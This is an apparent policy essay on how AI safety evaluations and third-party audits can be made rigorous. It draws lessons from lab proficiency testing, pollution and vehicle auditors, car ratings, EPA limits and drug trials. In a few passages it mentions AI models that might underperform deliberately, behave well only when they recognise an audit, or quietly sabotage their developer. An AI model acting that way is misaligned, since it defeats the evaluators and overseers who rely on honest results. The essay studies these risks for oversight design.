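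Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object to this use of evaluations unless the developer states and can justify its assumptions. For an existing system, the developer assumes that evaluators have thought of every way it could do harm, that a system which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that evaluators have elicited everything the system can do. They think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only need to do as well as criminals and can have better access to the system. They see no way at present to justify the assumption of full elicitation for a system that acts on its own, because it might have abilities that no evaluator knows how to find or might underperform deliberately.

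Known-answer tests partly address the objection about elicitation, because they replace an assumption with a measured rate. They do much less for the other two assumptions. The measured rate also has to hold for natural flaws. If an evaluator finds 95 per cent of planted flaws but only half that share of natural ones, a clean report reduces a 10 per cent chance of a flaw to 5.5 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Nobody can measure that difference directly, because a natural flaw that every evaluator has missed doesn't appear in anyone's records.

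Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably detect current Claude models openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They acknowledge that it might miss sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, or a model that behaves well whenever it recognises an audit. Their conclusion is reasonable, and ruling out the most blatant cases is useful, but this supports only a small part of a claim that the overall risk is very low.

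Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluations are worth running when the assumptions behind them are unproven. They disagree with current practice mainly about what should happen when those assumptions can't be justified. They propose that regulators could stop the development of high-risk systems whose developers cannot justify them, which they say is currently the case for many high-risk systems. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require each safety claim to state the evaluator's measured detection rate and the kinds of flaw that rate covers.

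### Laboratory regulation as a model for clinical AI

In *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) propose a framework, based more directly on the US system of laboratory regulation, for AI that helps clinicians make decisions. They consider the existing rules insufficient to ensure such tools are safe, effective and fair at the bedside. In laboratory testing, by contrast, both the federal government and the hospital have duties.

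Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* proposes borrowing local expertise, performance checks and monitoring, and external review from laboratory regulation. An AI tool's results can vary over time and from place to place, so a tool that worked well in the manufacturer's study may do worse in a particular hospital. Herman notes that the FDA does not oversee the bedside. Under this model, the hospital would have to show that the tool works on its own patients, with its own staff and equipment, and keep checking that it does.

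The laboratory medicine association ADLM similarly says in its position statement on AI that oversight should increase with the likelihood and severity of harm, so a tool that influences a diagnosis would get more scrutiny than one that handles paperwork. It also notes that CLIA already requires laboratories to validate and monitor their test systems, so part of the legal basis for this oversight exists wherever a laboratory uses AI.

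These proposals would test the organisation that uses an AI system, while auditing games test the organisation that evaluates one. A hospital that has to verify and monitor a tool is both its user and its evaluator. An organiser could test the hospital in the same way as an auditing game, for example by sending it past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some the tool is known to get wrong, and recording how many errors the staff catch.

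A regulator that copies CLIA would also copy a gap in it. *Is the current regulatory framework for direct-to-consumer microbiome-based tests sufficient*, an article on consumer protection, explains that a laboratory must verify that its test measures correctly, but not that the result is clinically meaningful. A hospital could similarly confirm that an AI tool detects a condition as accurately as the manufacturer promised without finding out whether detection benefits patients.

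## Why thresholds and auditors are lenient

A weak safeguard can pass an audit because the threshold is too low or because the auditor tests it too gently. Suppose a filter lets through 4 per cent of serious attacks. It passes if the regulator's limit is 5 per cent. It also passes a limit of 1 per cent if the auditor's attacks succeed only a fifth as often as serious ones, because the auditor then measures a failure rate of 0.8 per cent. Anyone who reads the rules can see that the 5 per cent limit is lenient. But an auditor who uses weak attacks certifies the filter as safer than it is, and people find out only if somebody repeats the test with better attacks.

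### The case for a low threshold

A regulator can have good reasons to set a low threshold. A participant that fails a compulsory scheme may lose the right to operate, while one that fails a voluntary scheme can fix the problem and carry on. Ricós and colleagues noted that compulsory laboratory schemes therefore keep their limits broad and remove only the worst performers.

A low threshold also produces fewer false fails, which can harm the public as well as the company. If an auditor wrongly fails a tool that helps nurses spot sepsis, hospitals go back to their previous methods, which may miss more cases. The harm from a false fail depends on the alternatives. When a frontier developer has to delay a new model, most users can continue with the previous one or a competitor's, so they usually lose less than a hospital with no substitute.

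Where joining is voluntary, an attainable standard also attracts more participants. Suppose ten developers have equal numbers of users, and all their safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time. If the standard is 1 per cent, two developers join and improve to meet it, which lowers the average failure rate to 4.2 per cent. If it is 3 per cent, nine join and the average falls to 3.2 per cent. The easier standard lowers the average further because more developers join and they still have to improve to meet it. A standard of 5 per cent would attract all ten but leave the average at 5 per cent, since none would have to improve.

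A standard may stay about as strict as its first draft. Farm animal welfare, for example, has several competing standards. Some mostly codify common industry practice and have nearly universal adoption, while independent charities maintain stricter ones with fewer participants. The people who revise a standard probably try to keep participation about the same, so they have little room to make it much stricter.

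The evidence for this anchoring is informal, but US laboratory testing fits the pattern, since CMS chose its new limits to produce the miss rate it was already seeing under the old ones. The College of American Pathologists is a counterexample, because it kept tightening its limit for haemoglobin A1c. Critics of an easy standard can also start a stricter one, as the welfare charities did, but companies can then choose the easier one.

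### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

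Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
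3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported particulate matter (fine dust and soot) at 75 to 100 per cent of the legal limit for 73 per cent of these plants, and above the limit for only 7 per cent. The colleges found 19 per cent of the plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit and 59 per cent above it.

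The repeated readings showed that true emissions did not cluster just below the limit. This rules out two innocent explanations for the cluster in the auditors' readings, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply or that the government set the limit where most plants already were. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass took less work than measuring and documenting a very low reading.

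Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some misreporting continued under the new arrangement. For particulate matter, its auditors put 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band below the limit, while the colleges put 14 per cent there.

Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new arrangement than at the others, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

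Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants became cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the threshold that changed behaviour in practice was well above the legal one. A plant slightly over the legal limit had little reason to spend money on getting below it.

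Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. This evidence is weaker, though, because the payments started at every plant in the group at once.

The changes would also probably work best together. If only the fee rose, an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If the only change were repeat visits, plants could still choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation, so auditors would still have a reason to be lenient. If the only change were random assignment, auditors paid the old price could not afford to take all the measurements.

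### Vehicle testers who compete for customers

The Gujarat experiment took away the customer's choice of auditor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies the effect of giving customers more choice, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. Most of these facilities also service and repair cars or sell fuel.

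The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so facilities cannot compete on price. Later repairs are worth far more to them than the test. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the following year, so a facility that applied the rules strictly risked losing their repair work.

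About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 cars in 100 failed, each additional competitor led to a pass for roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising with further competitors, up to about the sixth.

These are small effects, and areas with many garages might differ from other areas in ways that have nothing to do with leniency. But three comparisons point to competition as the cause:

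- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose test results are easier to manipulate, but had little effect on newer cars.
- It had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch to another facility.

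The study measures how much leniency each competitor adds, so it does not show how much leniency there would be without competition. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed an older type of test passed fraudulently.

New facilities responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and could not offer introductory discounts, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract business. A new market for AI audits would consist almost entirely of new firms, though they could also compete on price.

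In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some of them undercover, on its testers, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made facilities more lenient, so licensing and occasional inspections are evidently not enough to prevent leniency.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change, and legitimate repairs could not explain the improvement. A regulator that tightens a limit without changing how testers apply it may therefore get less than half of the extra strictness it intended.

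### Laboratories that choose an easier test

US laboratories can look for a more lenient proficiency testing programme, because they may join any approved one. Before the federal limits for haemoglobin A1c took effect, a laboratory whose results were 10 per cent too high would have failed the College of American Pathologists' test but could have passed the American Proficiency Institute's.

Federal rules require a laboratory to stay with a programme for a year before changing to another, and to notify CMS of the change. This prevents a laboratory from switching after every bad result, but the laboratory can still choose an easy programme and stay there. A common limit for all programmes, such as the one CMS introduced for haemoglobin A1c, removes most of the advantage of doing so. Some advantage may remain because programmes differ in the samples they send and the peer groups they use.

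A laboratory could also cheat by sending its test samples to a better laboratory and reporting that laboratory's answers. The rules prohibit this and prohibit laboratories from discussing their results before the deadline. A laboratory that intentionally sent its samples to another laboratory used to lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owner could not run any laboratory for two years.

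This could punish an honest mistake very heavily. Laboratories routinely send some patients' specimens elsewhere for confirmation, and they must treat test samples like patients' specimens, so staff could break the rule by following their normal procedure. In 2012 Congress allowed regulators to impose lighter penalties. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it banned outside help during a known-answer test, since many evaluators hire specialists for ordinary audits. The regulator could let evaluators use the same specialists in the test as they use for paying clients.

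### The same pressures on AI auditors

Most current laws and agreements let the developer choose its auditor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. It also reports that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

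Illinois already bans fees that depend on the result. The ban is useful, but evidence from New York suggests that it leaves auditors with much of their incentive to be lenient. Drivers there pay the same fee whether their car passes or fails, and testers are lenient anyway because they want the drivers to come back. An AI auditor paid a fixed fee would also know that the developer could hire someone else next year.

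AI auditors also depend on developers for access, as well as money. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. A few get earlier or deeper access through individual, confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. An auditor that writes a harsh report could therefore lose its access, even if a central fund pays its fee. Gujarat's law gave plants much less power over auditors, because a plant that did not submit an audit risked closure and losing its water and electricity.

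Because there are few frontier developers, each one is more important to its auditor. A vehicle tester that fails a car risks losing one customer among hundreds or thousands, while an AI auditor with four equally large clients risks losing a quarter of its income if it fails one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapse exposed failures by their auditors, as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

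AI auditors also have more discretion than vehicle testers. New York's testers manipulated results more where it was easy to do so, and it is very easy in AI evaluation. An auditor that wants a good result for a client can stop looking for better prompts a week early, without falsifying anything, and an outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from an honest shortage of time.

Finally, the developer can take special care with the version it submits for testing. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen's cars had devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested and make it behave differently. An AI developer could get a similar result without deceiving anyone. It has many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers, and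 would naturally submit its main product for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues call this problem "portfolio blindness". Suppose the audited version handles 60 per cent of all requests and fails on 0.5 per cent of them, while a version for business customers, with looser filters, handles the other 40 per cent and fails on 5 per cent. The developer's overall failure rate is then 2.3 per cent, which would exceed a limit of 1 per cent even though the auditor correctly passed the audited version.

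### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. The table compares them with the evidence from the other fields in this section.

| Proposal | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|
| Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor | Gujarat went further and assigned auditors at random, as part of a package that worked |
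| Ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company | Central payment was part of the same package |
| Independent checks on the quality of audits | Repeat visits were part of the same package, with tentative evidence of a separate effect |
| Accreditation of auditors | Gujarat's auditors and New York's vehicle testers had official approval and were lenient anyway |
| A body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation | The United States has had one for auditors of public companies since 2002, and conflicts of interest persist |
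| Disclosure of financial ties | Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the New York study tested it |
| A waiting period before moving between an auditor and a developer | Neither study tested it |

The proposals with the best evidence therefore change who picks and pays the auditor, and have someone repeat part of the work. Such reforms are rare. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no reform in force that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could work for the same plant, but false reports were still widespread.

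Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public oversight, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. The Gujarat arrangement is compatible with this, since the auditors there remained private firms. The plants lost control only over which firm audited them and how much it was paid.

The four assurance levels address a different part of the problem, which is how much an auditor can see:

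| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of the system with its filters on and off, interview key staff, and otherwise rely heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Repeat some of the company's own evaluations, interview staff from several departments, examine records of decisions, and check that the audited model is the one in use |
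| AAL-3 | Several years | Examine the inside of every model and investigate any area of concern |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for active attempts at deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, computers and management |

AAL-2 would help auditors detect a version specially prepared for the audit, because they would compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models. Testing a car on the road can similarly reveal a device that works only in the laboratory. Looking at several systems and at the company as a whole would also reduce portfolio blindness.

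But an auditor who can see more is not necessarily more willing to report it. In Gujarat, auditors could take accurate readings under either arrangement, but mostly did so only when they had an incentive to. Higher levels could even increase the pressure to be lenient, because an AAL-3 auditor would have a multi-year contract and would lose more if the client ended it. The levels therefore need to be combined with the independence safeguards, as Brundage and colleagues intend.

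Brundage and colleagues also expect that companies will often fix problems before the auditor publishes its results. This is good for safety, but most published audits will then be favourable, and outsiders will struggle to tell a strict auditor with a cooperative client from a lenient auditor. Auditors could show the difference by publishing the problems they first found as well as those that remained at the end.

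A regulator can't copy the Gujarat arrangement exactly. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. With data from hundreds of plants, they could see that false readings clustered just below the limit, but a regulator with five developers will never have enough audits to see such a pattern. If it repeated one audit in five, it would repeat about one a year. Randomly assigning auditors is also harder when only a few firms can test for a particular danger.

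Paying auditors for accuracy would need the most changes. In Gujarat, both sets of testers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large difference between their readings usually meant the auditor had misreported. Two AI evaluators can honestly disagree because one is better at elicitation, so paying them to agree could reward weak methods they share. A regulator could avoid this by basing the bonus on disguised tests with known answers.

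## Revising the threshold as practice changes

The acceptance limits for US laboratories stayed the same from 1992 to 2025, while instruments improved. This matters if the regulator chose the limits to pick out the worst performers, because such limits stop working once everyone passes. A limit that every supplier is meant to meet, such as one on lead in drinking water, doesn't need tightening just because they all meet it.

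A fixed threshold can also become uninformative even when nothing important has improved. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards to block 99 per cent of a set of attacks collected in 2025. By late 2026, developers have trained their filters on those attacks, and real attackers have switched to new ones. Every filter blocks 99.9 per cent of the old set, but some let through 5 per cent of the new attacks.

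A threshold tied to current practice can become stricter or more lenient without anyone deciding that it should. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the usual rate of progress, which the evaluator estimates to check whether a new system breaks the trend. If the usual rate is 10 points a year and the threshold is five times that, the threshold is 50 points a year. If the usual rate then doubles to 20 and the regulator re-estimates the trend, the threshold rises to 100, and a rate of 60 no longer sets off an alarm.

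### Revision rules for cars, factories and appliances

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores each car from 0 to 100 in four areas, and a car has to reach the mark in every one. These are the marks for five stars:

| Area | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving (for example, monitoring the driver's attention) | 60 | 70 | 80 |
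| Crash avoidance | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash protection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Help for rescuers after a crash | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Carmakers therefore know in 2026 what they will need in 2028. The BMW iX3 earned five stars in 2026 with 73 per cent for safe driving, according to Autotouring. Its scores would still be enough in 2027, but in 2028 it would be seven points short in safe driving. The rules let a car transfer up to five surplus points between neighbouring areas, but the iX3 would have only two to spare in crash avoidance, so it would get four stars.

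Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) fixes the tests for three years at a time. A rating lasts for the rest of its three-year period and two more periods, or between six and nine years. Each year, the manufacturer must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that no change would have lowered the rating. In Bodyshop Magazine's *Euro NCAP announces overhaul of testing procedures*, the programme's secretary general says the three-yearly review aims to reduce deaths and serious injuries. That aim is need-based, but the protocol does not derive the 80 per cent threshold from a number of deaths.

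The US Environmental Protection Agency has to start from current practice when it limits toxic air pollution. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2014), the limit for a type of plant with at least 30 existing sites must be no looser than the average emissions of the best-performing 12 per cent. If the cleanest 12 of 100 plants emit 2 units on average, the limit can't be higher than 2, so most of the other 88 have to improve.

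If EPA repeated the calculation after the plants had improved, the cleanest 12 might average 1 unit, and the limit would halve. Environmental groups argued in court that EPA had to recalculate whenever it revised a standard. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), following its earlier decisions. EPA must review its limits at least every eight years, but it can consider the cost and feasibility of new technology instead of recalculating the average. The 12 per cent rule therefore sets only the initial limit.

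The law also requires EPA to review the remaining harm once, within eight years of setting the first limit. EPA generally considers a cancer risk above 100 in a million unacceptable and must reduce it whatever the cost. Below that level, it weighs cost and feasibility when deciding how much extra protection would give "an ample margin of safety". Starting with a limit based on current practice and later checking whether it is safe enough is a useful model for AI, though EPA has not always kept to the schedule. It set limits for chromium plating in 1995, missed the deadline for the full reviews and issued the revised limits in 2012.

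The 12 per cent rule would not suit an industry as small as frontier AI. For types of plant with fewer than 30 sites, the law instead uses the average of the best five. In the earlier invented example, five developers have safeguards that fail 2, 3, 6, 9 and 20 per cent of the time. The best five are the whole industry, so the threshold would be the industry's average failure rate of 8 per cent, and three of the developers already do better than that.

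A regulator can also reverse a revision, as EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) shows. In 2012 the agency limited particulate matter from existing coal-fired power plants to 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. It decided in 2020 that no change was necessary, cut the limit to 0.010 in 2024 after a change of administration, and restored 0.030 in February 2026 after another. The stricter limit would have applied from July 2027, so no plant had to meet it.

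EPA argued that removing each unit of pollution would have cost far more than it had accepted for other industries. It also pointed out that its 2020 and 2024 reviews had found that the 2012 limit protected health with an ample margin. If those reviews were right, this is a respectable argument, because an estimate of how strict a limit needs to be can show when to stop tightening it. But EPA also dropped a requirement for continuous monitoring, which will leave it with less data on what the plants emit. Harvard EELP reports that the 2026 rule also gives a new legal basis for deciding when EPA must update such limits.

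Japan's Top Runner programme, introduced in 1998, sets energy efficiency targets for cars, appliances and other products. According to *Top Runner Program* (2015), an official guide, working groups find the most efficient product on the market and add the improvement they expect from new technology. The result becomes the target for a year three to ten years ahead. For small air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3 to 4 per cent better than the best products of 2005 (IEA, *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, 2017). If a manufacturer misses a target, the minister can publicise the failure and order it to comply, with penalties if it ignores the order (*Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*).

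The guide reports that every type of product improved by more than expected, which may mean the targets were too easy. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* argues that the best product on the market may be a poor measure of what is technically and economically feasible, and that the programme encourages small improvements rather than innovation. A company might also hold back its best product to avoid a harder target, although a leading company gains if its rivals have to catch up.

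Manufacturers meet the target on average, weighted by sales, so they can still sell an inefficient model if they sell enough efficient ones. Averaging makes sense for electricity, because a unit saved by one appliance offsets a unit wasted by another, but it would be dangerous for AI safeguards, because attackers would choose the weakest version.

### How repeated comparisons lower a standard

Drug trials show how a standard can decline even if every product passes a careful test. When an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical. Researchers may instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is not much worse than the existing one. The new drug may be cheaper, safer or easier to take, so a small loss of effectiveness can be worth accepting. But if the new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, these small losses can add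 up.

Suppose an infection clears up in 70 per cent of untreated patients and 90 per cent of those who take the original drug. A new drug passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a cure rate 10 or more percentage points below the comparator's. Each trial gives 400 patients the new drug and 400 the comparator. Five new drugs follow, each with a cure rate 3 percentage points lower than the one before.

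| New drug | True cure rate | Chance of passing against the previous drug | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Second | 84% | 80% | 39% |
| Third | 81% | 74% | 6% |
| Fourth | 78% | 69% | 0.3% |
| Fifth | 75% | 65% | Almost none |

All five drugs would pass in a row about 23 per cent of the time. The fifth drug improves on no treatment by only 5 points, compared with 20 for the original. Two more steps of the same size would produce a drug worse than no treatment.

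Statisticians call this "biocreep". It doesn't always happen, because new drugs may be better than the old ones as often as they are worse. The simplest protection is to keep the original drug as the comparator. Researchers can also derive the margin from the comparator's advantage over no treatment, for example by requiring the new drug to keep at least half of it. The fourth drug's advantage is 8 points, so the margin for the fifth would be 4 points instead of 10. The fifth drug's chance of passing would then fall from 65 to about 5 per cent. This second method works only if researchers still know how untreated patients would fare.

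AI developers could drift in the same way. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's assessment of risk depends partly on what other developers do, because it considers "marginal risk", the risk that a system adds to what already exists. If a regulator accepted any safeguard whose failure rate was at most 1 percentage point higher than its predecessor's, five successive releases could raise the rate from 1 to 6 per cent.

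### How quickly AI tests wear out

Every revision schedule described so far would be too slow for AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent for the leading AI systems when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50 per cent in March and planned to review it after three years, a system would have passed the threshold within about six months.

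ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, so these scores show only how quickly a test can become too easy. They also show why a threshold has to specify the software around the system. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the system's context. Comparing that figure with the March score would exaggerate the progress.

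Some tests were also faulty from the start. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that systems often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions. Audits also found many defective items in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks.

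Repairing a test can change which systems pass. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks in the hacking test reject every correct solution, and a system solves 16 of the other 70, which is below the ceiling of 20, so it passes. If the evaluator repairs the broken tasks and the system does equally well on them, it solves about 23 and fails, although its ability is the same. The regulator therefore has to decide whether it meant the ceiling to be 20 per cent of all tasks or of the tasks that worked.

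Replacing a capability test with a harder one can accidentally loosen the threshold. Planned Obsolescence observed that companies keep making their tests of dangerous abilities harder as systems pass the old ones. Suppose the ceiling on the old test was 50 per cent, and a system that scored 50 on it scores only 11 on the new one. If the regulator keeps the ceiling at 50, much more dangerous systems will pass. To avoid this, an evaluator can run both tests on several older systems and set the new ceiling at the score equivalent to the old ceiling, here 11.

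### Three reasons to change a threshold

A regulator might revise a threshold because the test has become less informative, because its own estimate of harm has changed, or because developers cannot meet the required level. These reasons call for different responses, so the regulator should state publicly which one applies.

| Reason | Appropriate response | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
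| The test has worn out or is defective | Repair or replace it, and match the new scores to the old | The required level of safety |
| The estimate of harm has changed | Recalculate the level, which may tighten or loosen it | The amount of harm that society tolerates |
| Developers cannot meet the level | Allow time, restrict use or refuse approval | The estimate of what the public needs |

In the earlier worked example, the tolerable failure rate was 1 per cent because people made 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the system. If new evidence doubles that number, the tolerable rate falls to 0.5 per cent. If the evidence halves it, the tolerable rate rises to 2 per cent, which justifies loosening the threshold. But if developers cannot get below 5 per cent, the threshold should stay at 1 per cent because the public still needs that level of protection.

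A regulator also has reason to check claims that nobody can meet a standard. When Euro NCAP published its early results, carmakers complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo did five months later. Such claims are sometimes correct. EPA's 2026 repeal also removed a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, partly because the agency had based that limit on too little data about the plants' varied boilers and fuels.

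### Anthropic's revision of its own policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will respond as its AI systems become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

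It also dropped hacking as a category, as Anterola and colleagues point out. The previous version had acknowledged that hacking ability could pose serious risks but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. A METR review that Anterola and colleagues cite found that 8 of 12 companies' policies of this kind included conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's main argument was that safety is "a collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on several developers. If one careful company stopped while its competitors continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of development. The company also argued that its tests often could not show clearly whether a system had crossed a threshold, and that no company could implement the strongest planned safeguards alone.

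Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Anterola and colleagues warn about pressure on stricter competitors, and the change adds to that pressure. The timing was also unfortunate, because two months after Anthropic dropped the hacking category, its Mythos Preview became one of the first systems to complete the simulated attack on a corporate network.

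Unclear tests are a reason to build better ones or leave a wider safety margin. The argument about competitors amounts to claiming that a developer can't meet the level, at least not without falling behind. Neither implies that the systems had become less dangerous. Anthropic can fairly reply that revising a commitment openly is better than quietly redefining the safeguards until they are easy to achieve, and that leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled the public. But the company was deciding what it owed the public while its own products were at stake. A regulator could have considered the same arguments and granted a temporary exemption without removing the commitment.

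### What a revision rule has to specify

A revision rule needs a trigger as well as a calendar, because sudden progress can occur between scheduled reviews. For a capability threshold, the trigger could be any system that gets halfway to the threshold. With the hypothetical ARC-AGI-3 threshold of 50 per cent, Claude Opus 5 would have triggered a review in July, about six weeks before GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold. Other triggers could include a serious incident, a set share of test items being found defective, and evidence that changes an input to the harm estimate by a factor of two or more.

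The rule also needs a maximum interval between reviews, so that a review happens even if nobody reports a problem. Six months would be reasonable for capability tests. Estimates of harm could have a yearly review, since gathering new evidence takes longer. A single review of these estimates would not be enough. EPA reviews remaining risk only once, which makes more sense for a pollutant whose effects are fairly stable than for AI systems that people keep finding new ways to misuse.

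Someone other than the developers should decide whether to revise the threshold. Top Runner's working groups include industry representatives, who help them learn what is feasible, but the groups also seek public comments and need a government subcommittee's approval. An AI regulator could take technical advice from developers in the same way and have a separate panel estimate the harm. The regulator should publish the evidence for any change, especially a loosening, because people who revise a standard tend to keep it close to the first draft or to what participants will accept.

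Those being tested need notice of a change, but not always years of it. Top Runner's process takes about a year and a half before the period for meeting the target begins. An AI regulator could give a few months' notice of a routine change and act at once if a system turned out to be dangerous. It should announce the required level and the type of test but keep the test items secret, so that developers cannot train on them. Planned Obsolescence recommends agreeing in advance on tests demanding enough to justify burdensome action, which would make it harder to dismiss an alarming result afterwards. The rule should also specify how long an existing pass lasts. Six to nine years, as for a car's rating, would be far too long for an AI system.

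Finally, the rule needs a need-based floor, a minimum level of protection that current practice cannot lower. For a safeguard:

- permitted failure rate = the lower of (a) the rate derived from tolerable harm and (b) the rate that good current practice achieves

If the estimate of harm permits a limit of 1 per cent and good practice achieves 0.4 per cent, the limit is 0.4 per cent. If good practice later slips to 3 per cent, the limit rises only to 1 per cent. The regulator can change the 1 per cent only by publishing a new estimate of harm. It could also leave out (b) if further tightening would cost a lot and prevent little harm, as the EPA argued about power plants.

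A developer whose safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time might still be able to release its system by allowing access only to vetted customers. If vetting cut serious attempts at misuse from 10,000 to 2,000 a year, a 5 per cent failure rate would keep harm within the same tolerated level. The developer would have to show that the vetting worked, and an auditor would have to check it.
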